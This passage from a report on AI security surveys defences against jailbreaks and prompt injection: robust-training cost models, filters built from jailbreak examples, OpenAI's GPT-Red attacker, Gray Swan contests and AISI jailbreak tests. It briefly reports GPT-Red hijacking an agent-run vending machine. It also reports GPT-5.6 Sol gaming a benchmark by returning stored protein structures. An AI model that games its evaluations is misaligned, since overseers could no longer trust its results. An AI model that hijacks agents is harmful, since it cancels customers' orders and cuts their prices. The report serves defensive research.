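Adversarial training helps even against attackers who can read the weights, but Raff and colleagues estimate that training a robust model can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as training an ordinary one. Using ten steps of projected gradient descent per example would account for only about an 11-fold increase, so the estimate must also include things like larger models or repeated runs.

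Their cost model can include this expense. If an ordinary error and a successful attack each cost c, a robust model pays for itself when

c > D / (pA − z)

Here D is the extra training cost per input the model will handle, p is the share of inputs that are attacks, A is the ordinary model's accuracy and z is the accuracy lost. Suppose robust training costs an extra $1 million and the model handles ten million inputs before the next retraining, so D is $0.10. With 95% accuracy, attacks in 1% of inputs and a loss of half a percentage point, the denominator is 0.0045, so robust training is worthwhile only if each error costs more than $22. If the loss is 0.95 percentage points or more, robust training is not worthwhile, however cheap it is.

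Actual losses can be larger. The reinforcement-learning defence of Zou and colleagues reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs by two to three percentage points. If a mistake on an ordinary input is as harmful as a successful attack, such a loss would be worthwhile only when attacks made up more than about 2% to 3% of inputs.

That defence did not stop attacks prepared on ordinary surrogate models, so Zou and colleagues combined it with adversarial training. Under Auto-PGD with the usual loss, the combined model kept 36.27% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 24.87% for adversarial training alone. This test can make a defence that disrupts gradients look stronger than it is, but the researchers also report that the combination did best against the full AutoAttack, transfer attacks and query attacks.

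Few companies seem ready to invest in defences. Raff and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which only six of 28 companies were prepared to assign staff to building robust models.

### Separate checks on inputs and outputs

A company can leave its main model unchanged and check its inputs and outputs with a smaller model, which is much quicker to retrain. Checking outputs has a further advantage against jailbreaks, because a harmful answer looks much the same whether the attacker used a gibberish suffix or a clever story. It is less useful against altered pictures, because a wrong description of a photograph usually looks like any other description.

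In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how few examples of a new jailbreak a company needs to see before it can block it. They noted that attackers had publicly broken even one of the best defences of the time within hours of its release, and proposed planning for quick repairs instead of seeking a perfect defence. They gave the defender one successful example of each of six known jailbreak methods. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations of each example with different harmful requests, and the researchers trained an input filter on them.

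The filter cut the success rate of familiar attacks by 99.6% on average. Peng and colleagues also tested altered versions of each method, such as Morse code when the filter had seen only other ciphers, and the success rate still fell by 93.6%. Filters based on text patterns did well on familiar attacks but much worse on altered ones.

The number of imitations mattered more than the quality of the model that generated them, so a company can improve its response by using more computing power to generate more. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, probably partly because the harmless requests used for training and testing came from the same collection.

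The experiment assumed that the company already had an example and could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. None of the six methods was a gradient-based attack. The researchers also chose the altered versions in advance, whereas a real attacker could keep trying until something got past the new filter.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system in daily use at Sangfor, a Chinese security company. Sangfor's staff confirm each new threat and supply at least 30 examples. AI agents then write about 4,000 training examples, check them and retrain the filter. About half of the training examples are harmless requests that resemble the attack. If attackers have been disguising requests in classical Chinese, for instance, the training set also includes harmless requests in classical Chinese, so that the filter doesn't learn to block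 the style itself.

The agents take 16 to 24 hours to update the filter, with about two hours of human work. The manual process took 40 to 90 hours. These were presumably working hours, since Ming and colleagues also say that each threat took from a few days to a couple of weeks. Staff could handle three or four new threats a month by hand, while the agents closed 14 of 15 in two months without further help, about twice the rate. The updated filter also outperformed larger ones on six new threats, though the larger filters had no chance to learn about those threats beforehand.

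A round begins only after people have confirmed the threat, so the 16 to 24 hours probably don't include the time it takes to notice it. Even without that time, 16 hours is longer than it took someone to forge a NeuralHash match.

*GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that finds its own examples instead of waiting for staff to supply them. It searches for new public collections of jailbreaks on a schedule the user sets, such as weekly or monthly, and favours popular ones. It can therefore learn a new method from these collections only after other people have documented it. It also saves and learns from any prompt that passes the input check but fails the output check, but it can't learn this way from an attack that passes both.

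### Controls outside the model

Raff and colleagues advise most companies to look for protection outside the model before paying for a robust one. They think the office in the Chinese tax fraud could have prevented much of the loss by using fingerprints, or better still by registering people in person and giving them cryptographic keys. For a system that identifies callers by voice, they suggest accepting calls only from registered phones, so that an attacker who fools the voice model would still need the right phone.

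They also recommend checking a random sample of the model's decisions by hand. This would help to fill the gap in their cost model, the unknown share of inputs that are attacks. If careful reviewers check n random inputs and find no attacks, the true share is below about

3 / n

with 95% confidence. Three thousand clean inputs would put it below 0.1%, which would be enough to rule out a costly robust model for many companies. The method works only if reviewers recognise an attack when they see one, which is easier with a mislabelled photograph than with a file that might be malware.

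Raff and colleagues did not measure how well any of these controls work; their case studies are judgements about what would have helped. In-person registration would be a heavy burden for a free online service, and the advice suits banks and tax offices better than it suits a chatbot with millions of anonymous users.

### GPT-Red and Gray Swan's contests

Defenders can also automate the search for attacks. *GPT-Red*, OpenAI's announcement of 15 July 2026, describes a system that does this. OpenAI trained GPT-Red and a group of defending models against each other. GPT-Red earned a reward when it got a defender to follow a planted instruction, and the defenders earned one for resisting and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. OpenAI then used those attacks to train GPT-5.6.

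All the published results come from OpenAI. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of prompt-injection scenarios it had not trained on, compared with 13% for human testers. After practising on a simulation, it also took control of a vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office, cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelled another customer's order.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol on GPT-Red's attacks, and the model failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. On OpenAI's hardest test of this kind, it failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no increase in needless refusals.

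The 0.05% figure measures resistance to the same attacker that supplied the training material, so a different attacker might do better. Another OpenAI result suggests this. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a type of attack that puts false reasoning into the model's input. The attack worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, and OpenAI reports a rate "below 10%" for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but the rate could still be many times higher than 0.05%.

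In its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports using the equivalent of more than 700,000 A100 GPU hours to look for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests. At $2 an hour, that would cost more than $1.4 million. Claudini's agents searched for better attack methods at a cost of a few hundred dollars. The tasks differ, but a defender has to look for every serious weakness, while an attacker needs only one. OpenAI also continues the search after release, and it reproduces, fixes and retests the jailbreaks that people report.

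Companies also pay outsiders to look for weaknesses. Gray Swan, which released nanoGCG, runs an online arena where people compete to make AI models break their rules. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a prompt-injection contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI.

In the first contest, in September 2024, some open models from Chinese companies failed within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic lasted many hours, but clever contestants could usually break them within about a day. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that models have since become much more robust and that fewer people are able and willing to attack them. The best contestant in the original arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, but setting up an attack on an agent now takes much more technical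 skill. Gray Swan sells testing to these companies, so it has some incentive to describe the work as difficult.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has more independent evidence that defences can improve. For AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, expert testers looked for universal jailbreaks in two systems released six months apart. Both tests used requests related to biological misuse, including weapons, which is the area companies guard most heavily. The testers took 10 minutes to break the first system and more than seven hours to break the second, about 40 times as long.

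Much of that gap arose because the testers could use a publicly known weakness to break the first system but had to develop a new jailbreak for the second. If they had published the jailbreak, the next person might have needed only minutes to break the second system, until the company fixed the flaw. Seven hours therefore measures how hard the second system was to break the first time, and that difficulty protects it only until someone shares the jailbreak.

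AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. Progress was uneven, as some recent systems could still be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, and safeguards were often much easier to bypass for requests outside biology. More capable models were not reliably safer, and differences in ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes the improvement mostly to the effort companies put into their defences, which suggests that a newer model won't solve the problem by itself.

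Safeguards on open-weight models have improved much less. Users can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals and switch off any separate checks, and the developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded.

Automation could also shorten those seven hours. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once a program can do the expert's work, expert time is a poor measure of safety, and computing cost may become a better measure.

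### Does withholding a tool buy time?

AISI argues that strong safeguards on leading models can create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a dangerous ability but few criminals can use it. Keeping an attack tool private might have the same effect. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it sells, and *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company considers the tool too dangerous to release.

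GPT-Red's basic method is publicly known, since RL-Hammer, the attack that Shilov and colleagues used, also learns from rewards. The scale is harder to copy, because OpenAI used as much computing power for GPT-Red as for some of its largest reward-based training runs. That should keep such a tool away from ordinary criminals for a while, but it is a weaker barrier for a rival company or a government.

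Withdrawing a tool after release is much less effective. CyberStrikeAI was a free platform that used AI agents for conventional hacking and was meant for testing systems with the owner's permission. ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, bought it in late September 2026. According to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026), ThreatBook withdrew it about two months later because attackers were using it. By then, users had made more than 1,300 copies of the project on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Independent copies, which ThreatBook warned people not to trust, are still online. Attackers can therefore keep using the tool, though without official updates and at some risk of installing a copy that someone has tampered with.

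A developer can also publish a description of a tool and withhold the code. In October 2026, AISI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested how well this works for biological AI tools. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents the training data for each of three tools, along with either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing it. The agents had no internet access and 12 hours on one graphics card. The table shows the best rebuilt version's score on one chosen measure, as a percentage of the original tool's score.

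| Tool | Best score | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular design tool with private code | 101.8% | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences | 112.5% | $19.22 |
| RFdiffusion3, which generates protein structures | 60.0% | $31.24 |

A score above 100% means the agent focused on that measure, not that it built a better tool. The figure for RFdiffusion3 leaves out GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored over 100% by returning known protein structures from a lookup table. Even the 60% version produced an unnatural range of structures, so the researchers did not count any attempt as a clear success.

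Withholding the details made little difference. On ProteinMPNN, the agents averaged 84.5% with only the abstract and 92.2% with the full paper. Some may have remembered the public code from training, since the researchers found signs of this in 17 of 24 attempts. But the molecular design tool's code had never been public, and the agents also matched its score. Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that developers cannot control who can use a tool just by withholding its code, and suggest looking at controls on the data instead.

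Keeping the code for gradient-based attacks secret probably offers even less protection. GCG and O-Attack need no training data, and their papers give the formulas, so an agent has less to rebuild. But an agent cannot recover a private model's exact weights from a paper, and training a substitute for GPT-Red would take far more than 12 hours on one card. Developers who want to delay attackers therefore have more to gain by withholding weights than code.
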